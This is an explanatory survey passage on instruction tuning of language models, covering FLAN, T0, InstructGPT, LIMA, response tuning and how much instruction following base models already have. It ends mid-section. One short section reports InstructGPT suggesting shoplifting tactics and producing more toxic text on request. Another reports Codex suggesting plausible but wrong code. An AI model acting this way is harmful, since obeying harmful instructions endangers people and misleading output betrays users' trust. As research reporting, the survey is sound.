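A well-written prompt can get a base model to carry out a task, but every user has to find one, and small changes in wording can make it fail. In 2021, three groups of researchers changed the model instead, so that a plain instruction would be enough. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues built the Natural Instructions dataset (*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*). Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained a Google model, named the result FLAN and called the method instruction tuning (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*). Sanh, Webson and colleagues trained a model called T0 (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*).

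All three groups reused existing datasets for tasks such as translation or answering questions about a passage. They added written instructions to the examples, fine-tuned a pretrained model to produce the right answers, and tested it on tasks left out of the training. A model trained on translation might just learn to translate, so only unseen tasks can show whether it has learned to follow instructions in general.

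| | Natural Instructions | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 tasks with 193,000 examples | 62 datasets in 12 clusters of similar tasks | 62 datasets covering 12 tasks |
| Model tuned | BART-base, 140 million parameters | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion | T5+LM, 11 billion |
| Unseen tasks | 12 of the 61 | One whole cluster at a time | Every dataset for four of the tasks |
| Main result | Score of 32 with instructions, 13 without | Beat GPT-3 without examples on 20 of 25 datasets | Matched or beat GPT-3 without examples on 9 of 11 datasets |

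### Academic tasks written as instructions

Like the Turking Test, Natural Instructions used the guidelines that researchers write for crowdworkers. Mishra and colleagues split the guidelines into small tasks and sorted the text of each under fixed headings, such as a one-sentence command, a definition, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers. People who followed the edited instructions got more than 96% of a sample right.

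The scores of 32 and 13 use a version of ROUGE and come from two BART models trained on the same 49 tasks, one with the instructions and one without. As the number of training tasks grew, the model trained with instructions improved on unseen tasks and the other did not. Both scored far below models trained directly on each test task, which averaged 66.

BART also beat GPT-3, which scored 24, but that comparison has two weaknesses. The GPT-3 engine was called "davinci-instruct", which suggests it was one of OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models, not the base model. GPT-3's score also depended heavily on the examples of bad answers. When the researchers removed them, it rose from 24 to 44, while BART's rose only from 32 to 35. A model that tends to continue patterns may well imitate examples of what to avoid.

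Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 did poorly on prompts without examples because they look unlike the text it was pretrained on. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one. For each cluster of similar datasets they wanted to test, they then trained a separate model, leaving that cluster out of the training data.

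FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had no examples in its prompt, and on 10 when it had them. These counts use the FLAN template that did best on separate development data, and the GPT-3 scores are the published ones. FLAN started from a different base model, LaMDA-PT, so its gain over untuned LaMDA-PT is better evidence of the effect of tuning. That gain was significant on most datasets. In that comparison, though, the untuned model received GPT-3's prompts, because Wei and colleagues considered it unsuitable for natural instructions.

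Tuning helped least when the prompt was already the beginning of a text. On seven tasks that mostly amounted to finishing a sentence or a paragraph, FLAN beat its untuned version on only three. This fits the document account well, because the right response to such a prompt is to continue it, which the untuned model already does. The instructions themselves also mattered, since the model did substantially worse on unseen tasks when Wei and colleagues trained it on bare inputs and outputs or gave only the name of the dataset.

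Tuning also lowered scores on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, possibly because learning roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity. The result for the much smaller BART doesn't contradict this, since its score of 13 came from a model trained on the same tasks without instructions, not an untuned one.

For T0, Sanh and colleagues collected prompts through an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. Their main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, though T0 was trained on only part of it. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on unseen tasks and reduced how much scores varied with a prompt's wording, which was a serious problem with base models.

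T0 also learns differently from GPT-3. One component reads the input and another writes the output, and tuning trains the model to generate only the output. GPT-3 learned in pretraining to predict both commands and the text that follows them. The difference is only partial, because T5+LM, the model T0 was tuned from, had already trained on 100 billion tokens of web text with the ordinary next-token objective.

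Sanh and colleagues suspect that much of base models' ability to do tasks without examples in the prompt comes from web pages that happen to contain explicit training data, such as lists of trivia questions with answers. Instruction tuning deliberately supplies many more such pairs.

On tasks with a fixed set of options, the T0 researchers only compared the probabilities of the options, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3. The scores show that tuning made the right answer more probable than the wrong ones, but not how often the model would have complied and answered if left to write freely.

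### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI started from its customers' requests instead of academic datasets. It had put an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021, before any of the three papers appeared, and customers began sending it instructions. Ouyang and colleagues give invented but realistic examples of prompts to GPT-3 and to early InstructGPT models. One GPT-3 example is a heading about baby names followed by a numbered list that breaks off after the second name. One InstructGPT example simply asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

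About 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, produced the human data. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote the response they would want for each of 12,725 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those responses.
2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for each of 33,207 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences.
3. The model from the first step wrote responses to 31,144 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning method called PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores.

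The first step uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on text in which a good response always follows the prompt. In the mixture formula, this makes documents with a response far more probable after a command. There were fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because contractors wrote 11,295 of the prompts and OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by changing the worked examples shown with it. The responses were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' own prompts.

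The data also taught the model that not every prompt is a command. Nearly 18% of the prompts in the first step were in what the researchers call continuation style, such as the opening of a story. The contractors had to work out what the user wanted, so for these prompts the right response was to continue the text.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

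−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w is the output the contractor preferred, y_l is the other output, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that a contractor would prefer y_w. If the reward model scores the two equally, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred output one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If it gets the order wrong by one point, the loss is 1.31.

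The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who labeled its training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors on the team about 70% of the time. This is close to the limit, since contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

The third step maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

plus γ times the average of log π(z). Here π is the model in training, π_SFT is the model trained on demonstrations, y is the response, and z is a text from GPT-3's pretraining corpus. The term with β penalizes responses that have become much more probable than they were under the supervised model. Without such a penalty, the model could drift toward odd text that happens to get high scores. The term with γ is the ordinary next-token objective, so OpenAI kept training the model to predict web text while it taught it to satisfy contractors.

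The researchers added that last term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at several standard tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | Tuned without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage, F1 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need some calculation, F1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
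| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the right ending, % correct | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call this loss of performance an alignment tax. The pretraining text recovered most of it on three of the tests, but little on DROP. GPT-3's translation score here is much higher than the 21.2 that Brown and colleagues reported without examples. The test sets differ, and the new prompt also labelled the French and English lines, which Reynolds and McDonell had found to help a great deal.

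### What the contractors preferred

The main test compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix to prompt it to follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the team used the one with the highest reward-model score.

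Contractors preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge than one over 100 times its size, so contractors probably preferred it because it followed the prompt's instructions and did so in a suitable way.

People still preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin when the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The researchers ran this test because most of the original prompts were written for a tuned model, which might have explained why GPT-3 lost. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

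OpenAI also tuned two versions of the largest GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN data and the other on about a million from the T0 data. On a scale from 1 to 7, contractors rated both higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with the prefix, and lower than GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 version 79 ± 4% of the time.

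Ouyang and colleagues think academic datasets cover too narrow a range of requests. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is a convincing reason why the academic data helped less on this test, but InstructGPT also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the comparison does not show which data would be better for other uses.

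OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work done by a machine performing 10^15 operations per second for a day. Training on demonstrations took 4.9 units and training the full InstructGPT took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, these come to about 1.8% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little training can teach few new ones.

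The cost is only indirect evidence for this, but other results are consistent with it. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although over 96% of its training prompts were in English and few concerned code. Later researchers tested the idea more directly by tuning models on very little data.

### Compliance is not the same as winning

A win rate combines several qualities of an output. The contractors had instructions to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. An output could lose because it rambled, made something up or gave bad advice, even if it did what the user asked. The guidance for borderline cases was to choose the output the contractor would rather receive from a customer assistant.

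The 85% figure is therefore compatible with very different rates of compliance by GPT-3. Suppose that InstructGPT always attempts the task and always wins when GPT-3 does not attempt it. If GPT-3 attempted 60% of tasks and InstructGPT won three quarters of those comparisons, InstructGPT's win rate would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. If GPT-3 attempted 90% and InstructGPT won five sixths of those comparisons, the win rate would also be 85%.

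Ouyang and colleagues measured compliance separately by having contractors mark whether each output failed to follow the correct instruction or task. GPT-3 failed more often than InstructGPT, though the paper shows the rates only in charts. Contractors also marked whether the output met explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and InstructGPT did better there too. On tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This last difference concerns accuracy, since a base model could make things up while plainly attempting the task.

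The prefix gives a rough idea of how much of the gap prompting can close. It lowered InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%, removing 14 of the 35 points above an even 50%. Some of that improvement may be in tone rather than compliance, because the researchers chose the prefix using a reward model trained on overall preferences. Similarly, reinforcement learning probably mostly improved the quality of responses, since the model trained on demonstrations had already learned to respond to commands.

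A model that follows instructions better can also follow harmful ones more readily. When the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 wrote more questions, but InstructGPT suggested tactics such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee. When told to complete sentences in maximally biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.40 on an automatic toxicity score, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training. The researchers call obedience to harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

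### The dispute over "misaligned"

Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective misaligned because it differs from the goal of following a user's instructions. OpenAI's announcement says the models themselves "aren't aligned with their users". On the simulator view, calling a base model misaligned is misleading, because the model was trained to continue documents and is doing so when it follows an exam question with another exam question.

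Chen and colleagues (2021) had already proposed an informal test for misalignment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, their paper on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. A system is misaligned if people want it to do some task and it is "capable" of doing so but "chooses" not to. They note that Codex, like other models trained to predict the next token, produces code as similar as possible to its training data. If a user's code contains subtle mistakes, Codex may therefore suggest code that looks good but is wrong, even when it could do better.

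By this test, GPT-3 was misaligned on at least one prompt. It answered the question about the list C in about half of its attempts, so it could attempt the task, but it did something else in the other half. GPT-2's failure to name the ninth letter of a sentence probably does not count, because there is no sign that it could do the task. Applying the test properly requires separate evidence of ability, such as success with a better prompt, since a failure on a bare command could come from either inability or misalignment.

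The word "chooses" fits less well, because the same model with the same prompt answers in one run and writes multiple-choice options in the next, depending on the random draw of tokens. Chen and colleagues put both "capable" and "chooses" in quotation marks, so they were presumably aware of the difficulty. Someone who takes the simulator view could accept every fact in the test and object only to calling the result the model's choice.

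The test also depends on what people want from the model. A base model's tendency to write the user's next message was useful to Kang and colleagues but is a fault in an assistant. "Misaligned" therefore describes a mismatch between a model and a purpose, and it fits GPT-3 as a product for customers who type commands. It does not imply that pretraining failed, and OpenAI kept the next-token objective as part of InstructGPT's training.

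The two descriptions could lead to different expectations about larger models. Chen and colleagues predicted, based on how Codex's errors changed with size, that misalignment would probably persist and even get worse with more data, parameters and training. That is plausible for faulty code, because a better predictor is better at recognizing and matching faulty surrounding code. For commands, the document account doesn't imply a general trend. A better predictor could write a more convincing worksheet or a better answer, depending on which the corpus makes more probable after the command.

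## How much of instruction following the base model already has

OpenAI concluded that tuning mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, the amount of tuning needed may depend on what was missing before. A base model might not connect commands with their answers, so that a tiramisu recipe is no more probable after a request for one than after a request for a poem. Or it might make that connection but give every answer too little probability, because some other kind of text is more probable after a command. In the mixture formula, such a model would predict well within documents that contain answers but give those documents too little weight. A small amount of tuning could then be enough, because it would only have to shift the weight.

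### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on just 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from Reddit's story-writing forum. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. They wanted varied prompts but responses uniformly in the style of a helpful assistant, so they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers.

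Crowdworkers compared LIMA with commercial models on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's response, or saw no clear difference, in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. Of 50 responses the researchers read themselves, 44 met the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 16 responses did.

From this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. The experiment shows that a strong base model needs very few tuning examples. But each example paired a prompt with a fitting response, so the model could have learned the link between prompt and response from them.

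### Ranking the right answer above a wrong one

In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues tested base models for the link directly. They took random pairs of instructions from a public set called Alpaca and checked whether the model satisfied

p(response | instruction) > p(another instruction's response | instruction)

A model with no link would pass about half the time. The pass rates were as follows, with the tuned versions trained on LIMA's data:

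| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Tuning did not improve the ranking. A base model can pass the test and still never answer, because both probabilities may be far lower than the probability of another command.

The test can both understate and overstate a model's ability to match responses to instructions. It compares the probabilities of whole texts, and long texts have low probabilities. A fitting response of 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 10^−30, while an irrelevant one of 30 tokens at 0.2 per token has about 10^−21, so the model fails. Some of the failures may be of this kind. On the other hand, a randomly chosen wrong response is usually about a different topic, so a model could often pass just by favouring text that shares words with the instruction.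 Passing shows that the model connects a tiramisu request with tiramisu text, but not that it distinguishes a recipe from a history of the dessert.

### Training on responses alone

If the link is already there, a model should learn to follow instructions without seeing any. Hewitt and colleagues took the LIMA data, replaced every instruction with an empty string and minimized

−log p(response | empty string)

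Response tuning trains a model on answers without the commands they belong to. It could work because the base model already ranks the right answer above other answers. Suppose that after some command a base model gives the right answer a probability of 1%, an answer to a different command 0.1%, and another command 98.9%. If response tuning makes all answer-like text 1,000 times as probable relative to the rest, the right answer rises to 83%, and the other two end up at about 8% each.

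Each model was compared with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions with a language model as judge. The win rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long outputs, and 50% would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

Response tuning may work because some responses begin by restating the question, which would give the model a kind of instruction. GPT-4 found 99 of these among the 1,030 responses and rewrote them. Response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of comparisons when trained on the altered data, though this figure varied more between training runs.

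An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran the same kind of experiment independently, with newer models and human raters. The raters judged responses to 805 instructions. This is the share they found unacceptable, with LIMA again as the training data:

| Base model | Untuned | Trained on responses only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
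| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 17% | 14% |

These numbers are easier to interpret than win rates, because an unacceptable response is one that is irrelevant, unclear or incomplete, or that otherwise fails to address the request. Raters also counted repeated text and unrelated additions as unacceptable, so some of the untuned outputs they rejected may have contained an answer followed by such text.

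Training on instruction-response pairs did help with detail. On a test that splits each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them untuned, 69% after training on only the responses from Alpaca, and 77% after training on the full pairs. One instruction asked for exam questions with keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The model trained only on responses put the keywords first and used commas.

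An and colleagues also have the best evidence that the link involves more than shared words. They mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without any instructions. Gemma-2-9B then refused 72% of unsafe requests and 20% of harmless ones worded to look unsafe, compared with 24% and 14% without the added refusals. If it had learned only how often to refuse, it would have refused safe and unsafe requests equally. Nothing in the tuning data showed which requests the refusals suited, so the model must have been able to tell. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B still refused only about 25% of unsafe requests.

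### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still shows the model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues next used training data that would be bad answers to almost any request. They tuned each base model on a single task, such as writing a poem from its title, and then gave it the general AlpacaEval instructions. The win rates against the instruction-tuned model were:

| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
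|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Asked how US states got their names, the recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, but then gave a somewhat coherent list of states and the origins of their names. The maths-tuned model used the notation of its training data on problems that closely resembled that data. On most other instructions, the only trace of its training was a final line with four hash marks and a number, as in the maths solutions.

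The exception was the chess-tuned model, which responded to nearly everything with a chess game, including the question about the states. The researchers suspect this is because chess games begin with one of a few standard moves, so their openings are very predictable. That fits the earlier observation that the first few tokens largely determine what kind of text follows.

These models were tuned on instructions paired with responses, though only of a very narrow kind, so the experiment isolates the link between the two less cleanly than response tuning does. It still shows that the tuning data need not resemble the answers the model later gives. Poems and maths solutions have little in common except that each follows a request, carries it out and then stops.

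### Halves of web texts

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, went further and used no requests. They took 80,000 texts from OpenWebText, a public counterpart of GPT-2's WebText, and split each one somewhere in its middle half. An instruction-tuned model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, wrote a new continuation of the first part. They then trained models to produce that continuation with the first part as the prompt.

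Both models improved only when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the second halves of the training texts. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10, Llama-2-7B scored 3.88 untuned, 3.82 after training on the original texts, and 5.12 after training on texts with GPT-4 Turbo's second halves. Meta's own tuned version scored 6.27. Mistral-7B scored 3.73 untuned, 3.57 with the original texts, and 7.29 with GPT-4 Turbo's continuations, which is higher than the 6.84 scored by Mistral's first tuned version.

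Tuning on ordinary web text is just more pretraining, so the lack of any gain from it is unsurprising. Continuations written by tuned models must contain something that web text does not, perhaps an orderly style, a habit of finishing, or an explanatory tone. To check whether the GPT-4 judge favoured text like its own, Xie, Syu and Lee used 10,000 continuations from three of Anthropic's Claude models instead, and Mistral-7B still scored between 6.45 and 6.87. Their work is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to answer without seeing commands, but weak evidence that ordinary writing can teach it to. The same is true of a small experiment by An and colleagues. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts and got appropriate responses, but GPT-4o had first cleaned up the excerpts and adjusted their tone.

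### A hand-written adapter

If such different kinds of training all produce answers, the change they make may be a simple one. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by writing the change by hand and leaving the base model's parameters alone. At every position, they multiplied the base model's probability for each token w by a second probability from a set of rules:

p_a(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x)

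Here x is the text so far, and ∝ means that the program rescales the products to add up to 1. The rules give each token a score s, which in effect multiplies its base probability by e^s before the rescaling. There are three rules:

1. **End the text sooner as it gets longer.** The end-of-text token gets a score of 15 × length / 250. After 100 tokens the score is 6, a factor of about 400. Where the base model gave the ending a probability of 0.1%, this rule alone would raise it to about 29%.
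2. **Shift 15 words by a fixed amount.** Angle brackets and the vertical bar, which occur in the chat markers, get −4. The word "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, because the base model used such words to refuse harmless requests. List and heading symbols, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. **Penalize repetition.** Every token already used gets −1.5, which divides its probability by about 4.5.

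With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, about as often as after tuning on maths problems. Removing one rule at a time lowered the win rate in each case:

| Rules in use | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All three | 24.4% |
| Without the 15-word shift | 16.3% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3% |
| Without the rising end-of-text score | 10.4% |
| None (base model) | 2.4% |

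None of the rules refers to the content of the instruction, so whatever connects the output to the request must come from the base model. This is the most direct evidence that the connection exists before tuning. The rules mostly correct known faults of base models, such as running on after an answer and falling into loops. Removing the end-of-text rule caused the biggest loss, so a good part of the apparent failure to obey may come from not stopping after the answer.

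The repetition rule may also discourage the base model from writing a slightly altered copy of the command, which is what GPT-3 did with the moon landing. The code in the paper's appendix penalizes words from the instruction as well as words from the response.

The adapter is far from a full substitute for tuning. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of its responses without selecting them and judged only one, about the rules of kickball, to be a good answer. When asked how the states got their names, the adapted model wrote a general introduction to the United States, which suggests that the base model picked up the topic but not the precise request. The researchers also chose the rules and weights by hand using a separate set of 56 instructions, so some of the information still came from people who knew what answers look like.

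### Markers, win rates and unpublished data

All the models in these comparisons, including the untuned one that won 2.4%, received the instruction inside a chat template, not as a bare command. When Hewitt and colleagues used meaningless letters as labels, response-tuned Llama-2-7B still won 41.8%. But those labels still separated the instruction from the response, and response tuning also taught the model that the second marker precedes an answer. The experiments don't show how these models would continue a command typed without any markers.

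Meta has not published Llama 2's pretraining data, so the model may already have trained on instructions with answers. The refusals that the second rule had to suppress are a small hint that its data included text written by or about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning experiments on OLMo, whose developers say they did not intentionally include instruction data, and reached similar conclusions. An and colleagues also found that OLMo trained on responses alone won 37% of comparisons against the version trained on instruction-response pairs. Neither check rules out that OLMo's corpus included instructions by accident, or ordinary forum threads from which a model could learn that answers follow questions.

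Nearly all these results rest on a judge's preferences, which can be badly misleading, as Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%.

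Raghavendra and colleagues counted errors of format and errors of reasoning separately. About 100 examples were enough to fix most format errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an over-simplification, since tuning does improve abilities such as mathematical reasoning. On the narrower question of why base models don't answer, their results agree with LIMA's, because a model learns the form of an answer from few examples.

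The base versions of OLMo 2 could already track the objects in a story, but they were poor at showing it in an answer. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned versions beat the base versions by up to 52.4 percentage points when the test asked an open question. On an implicit version of the same task, tuning brought no improvement, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

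Even if a small change is enough to make a base model answer, instruction tuning may work differently. According to *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues found that tuning alters attention heads so that they capture relationships relevant to the instruction, and reorients other internal representations towards users' tasks. This is compatible with the adapter result, which shows only that simple rules can get a model part of the way to following instructions.

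### Do tuned models use the instruction?

The case for a link in base models assumes that the tuned models follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023) questioned that assumption in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* They tuned T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on a collection of over 800 tasks descended from Natural Instructions. In one version, they cut the definitions of classification tasks down to the list of permitted labels and removed the definitions of tasks that required free writing.

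The stripped definitions worked almost as well as the complete ones on new tasks. Tuning T5 on one example from each task raised its accuracy on the classification tasks from 12.8% to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% from guessing randomly among the permitted labels. The share of outputs that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, so most of the early gain probably came from learning to give an answer of the right form.

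Each prompt also contained two worked examples, so the model could have worked out the task without reading the definition. This makes the result less damaging than it sounds. The result also partly agrees with response tuning, since in both cases the form of the output accounts for most of the gain. Kung and Peng note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree, but they did not study this. Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, was a partial exception. When they gave it stripped definitions at test time, its score on free-writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it was evidently using the definitions.

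Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, varied the instruction for a task in which the model chose "yes" or "no" to say whether one sentence follows from another. Of their more than 30 prompt templates, some asked the right question, some asked a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some inserted an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes for stock.

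Given solved examples, every model did as well with an irrelevant sentence as with a proper instruction, including GPT-3, which saw the examples in its prompt. Without examples, GPT-3 and the other models without instruction tuning scored only slightly above chance. T0, which was trained on hundreds of instructions for other tasks, did better, but its 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. Only T0++, trained on more datasets, responded differently to each kind of template.

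GPT-3's near-chance score is harder to reconcile with the idea that base models merely give answers too little probability. The researchers compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a low probability for both would not have affected the score, even if GPT-3 was more likely to write another question. In the ranking test, the wrong response was usually about something else, but here both answers fit the question equally well, and choosing between them requires reading the two sentences correctly. The task itself may have been too hard for GPT-3, since models at the time were weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Either way, a high pass rate on the ranking test does not mean that a model will choose the right answer from several plausible ones.

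### Older and smaller models

GPT-2 is an even harder case for the idea that base models already link commands to answers, since it failed nearly all of the Turking Test's short commands and gave no synonym in Giles Thomas's transcripts. If GPT-2 had that link and only needed a push towards answering, it should have produced some answers when a transcript ended with the assistant's label.

The evidence for a link comes from models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Within that range, the smaller Gemma did worse than the larger one after training on responses alone. Gemma-2-2B is not much bigger than GPT-2, but it had trained on 2 trillion tokens, several times as many as GPT-3. A base model probably acquires the link gradually from pages where answers follow requests, and the more text it has trained on, the less tuning has to add. GPT-2's parameters are public, so anyone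 could use the ranking test to measure how much of the link it had, preferably with wrong answers on the same topic as the right one.

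## Why many later base models do answer commands

Base models of the last few years are more likely to answer a command than GPT-2 or GPT-3 were. In *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) used three language models to write texts for an eye-tracking study, including Microsoft's Phi-2, which had no instruction tuning. They still found Phi-2 adept at following instructions, presumably because of its pretraining data. In Giles Thomas's transcripts, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave relevant replies where a GPT-2 model two and a half times its size wrote rows of question marks.

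The change is uneven. An and colleagues tested four base models from 2024, and raters rejected at least 94% of the models' untuned replies, though partly because answers ran on. Ministral-3-8B-Base, released in December 2025, continued a request as if it were part of a homework-help page. These studies used different prompts and standards, so they can't show how much compliance has risen.

Three developments could explain why later base models answer commands more often. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted conversations with chatbots and pages that chatbots wrote, and web crawls collect both. Some developers deliberately put instructions with answers into the pretraining corpus. Newer models are also better at the tasks people ask for. These changes happened in the same few years, often to the same models, so their effects are hard to separate.

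### Chatbot text in the crawl

In a chatbot transcript, a command can open the document with no title or earlier items above it, and the text that follows usually carries it out. Few older web formats have both features. Under the mixture formula, even a small number of transcripts could matter. Suppose one page in 10,000 is a transcript, and a request like the one about the moon landing is 5,000 times as probable in a transcript as on an average other page. After that request, the probability that the document is a transcript is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If one page in 1,000 were a transcript, the probability would be 83%.

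Measuring the share of transcripts in recent crawls would settle how much weight this explanation deserves. Large public collections of real conversations exist, such as WildChat and LMSys, but a downloadable dataset may add little to a crawl of ordinary web pages.

Pages written by chatbots could make a base model more likely to answer commands, even if the pages contain no commands. Xie, Syu and Lee tuned models on web texts whose second halves came from GPT-4 Turbo, and the models became much better at answering requests. Tuning on the original second halves did not help. A crawl with many chatbot-written articles might have a similar but weaker effect. This inference is loose, because every one of their training examples had a model-written ending, whereas a crawl mixes such text with a great deal of human writing.

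A quality filter may increase the amount of assistant-like text in the training data even if the developer adds no instructions and doesn't intend this effect. The DCLM-fasttext filter, for example, favours pages that resemble a collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, so it probably also favours pages that a chatbot wrote.

### Question-and-answer data added on purpose

Several developers have used language models to rewrite or extend the pretraining corpus. *FineInstructions*, by Ajay Patel, Colin Raffel and Chris Callison-Burch, cites the technical report for Microsoft's Phi-4, from 2024, as one example of model-written text in pretraining. It also compares three earlier ways of transforming web documents:

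- **Instruction Pre-Training** (2024) uses a model trained on academic question-answering datasets to write questions and answers for each document.
- **WRAP** (2024) has a model rephrase web pages.
- **Nemotron-CC** (2024) has a model rephrase good pages from Common Crawl, write questions and answers about them, and extract or list the knowledge they contain.

The question-writing methods usually put their questions after the document, as in a reading-comprehension exercise. One is "What club does Helen like?", which nobody could answer without the passage. A model trained on this material gets plenty of practice answering questions about a preceding text, but a bare command has no text before it.

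Other developers pretrain only on dialogues. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes very small models for personal devices, pretrained from scratch with the ordinary next-token loss on three collections of instruction dialogues. The developers kept the English conversations and put them all in one chat format, with special tokens at the boundaries between turns. The corpus has 1.485 billion tokens, about half a percent of what GPT-3 trained on. In this training data, a command is normally followed by an answer.

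### Turning documents into instructions and answers

*FineInstructions* applies the same idea to a web-sized corpus. The method has four steps:

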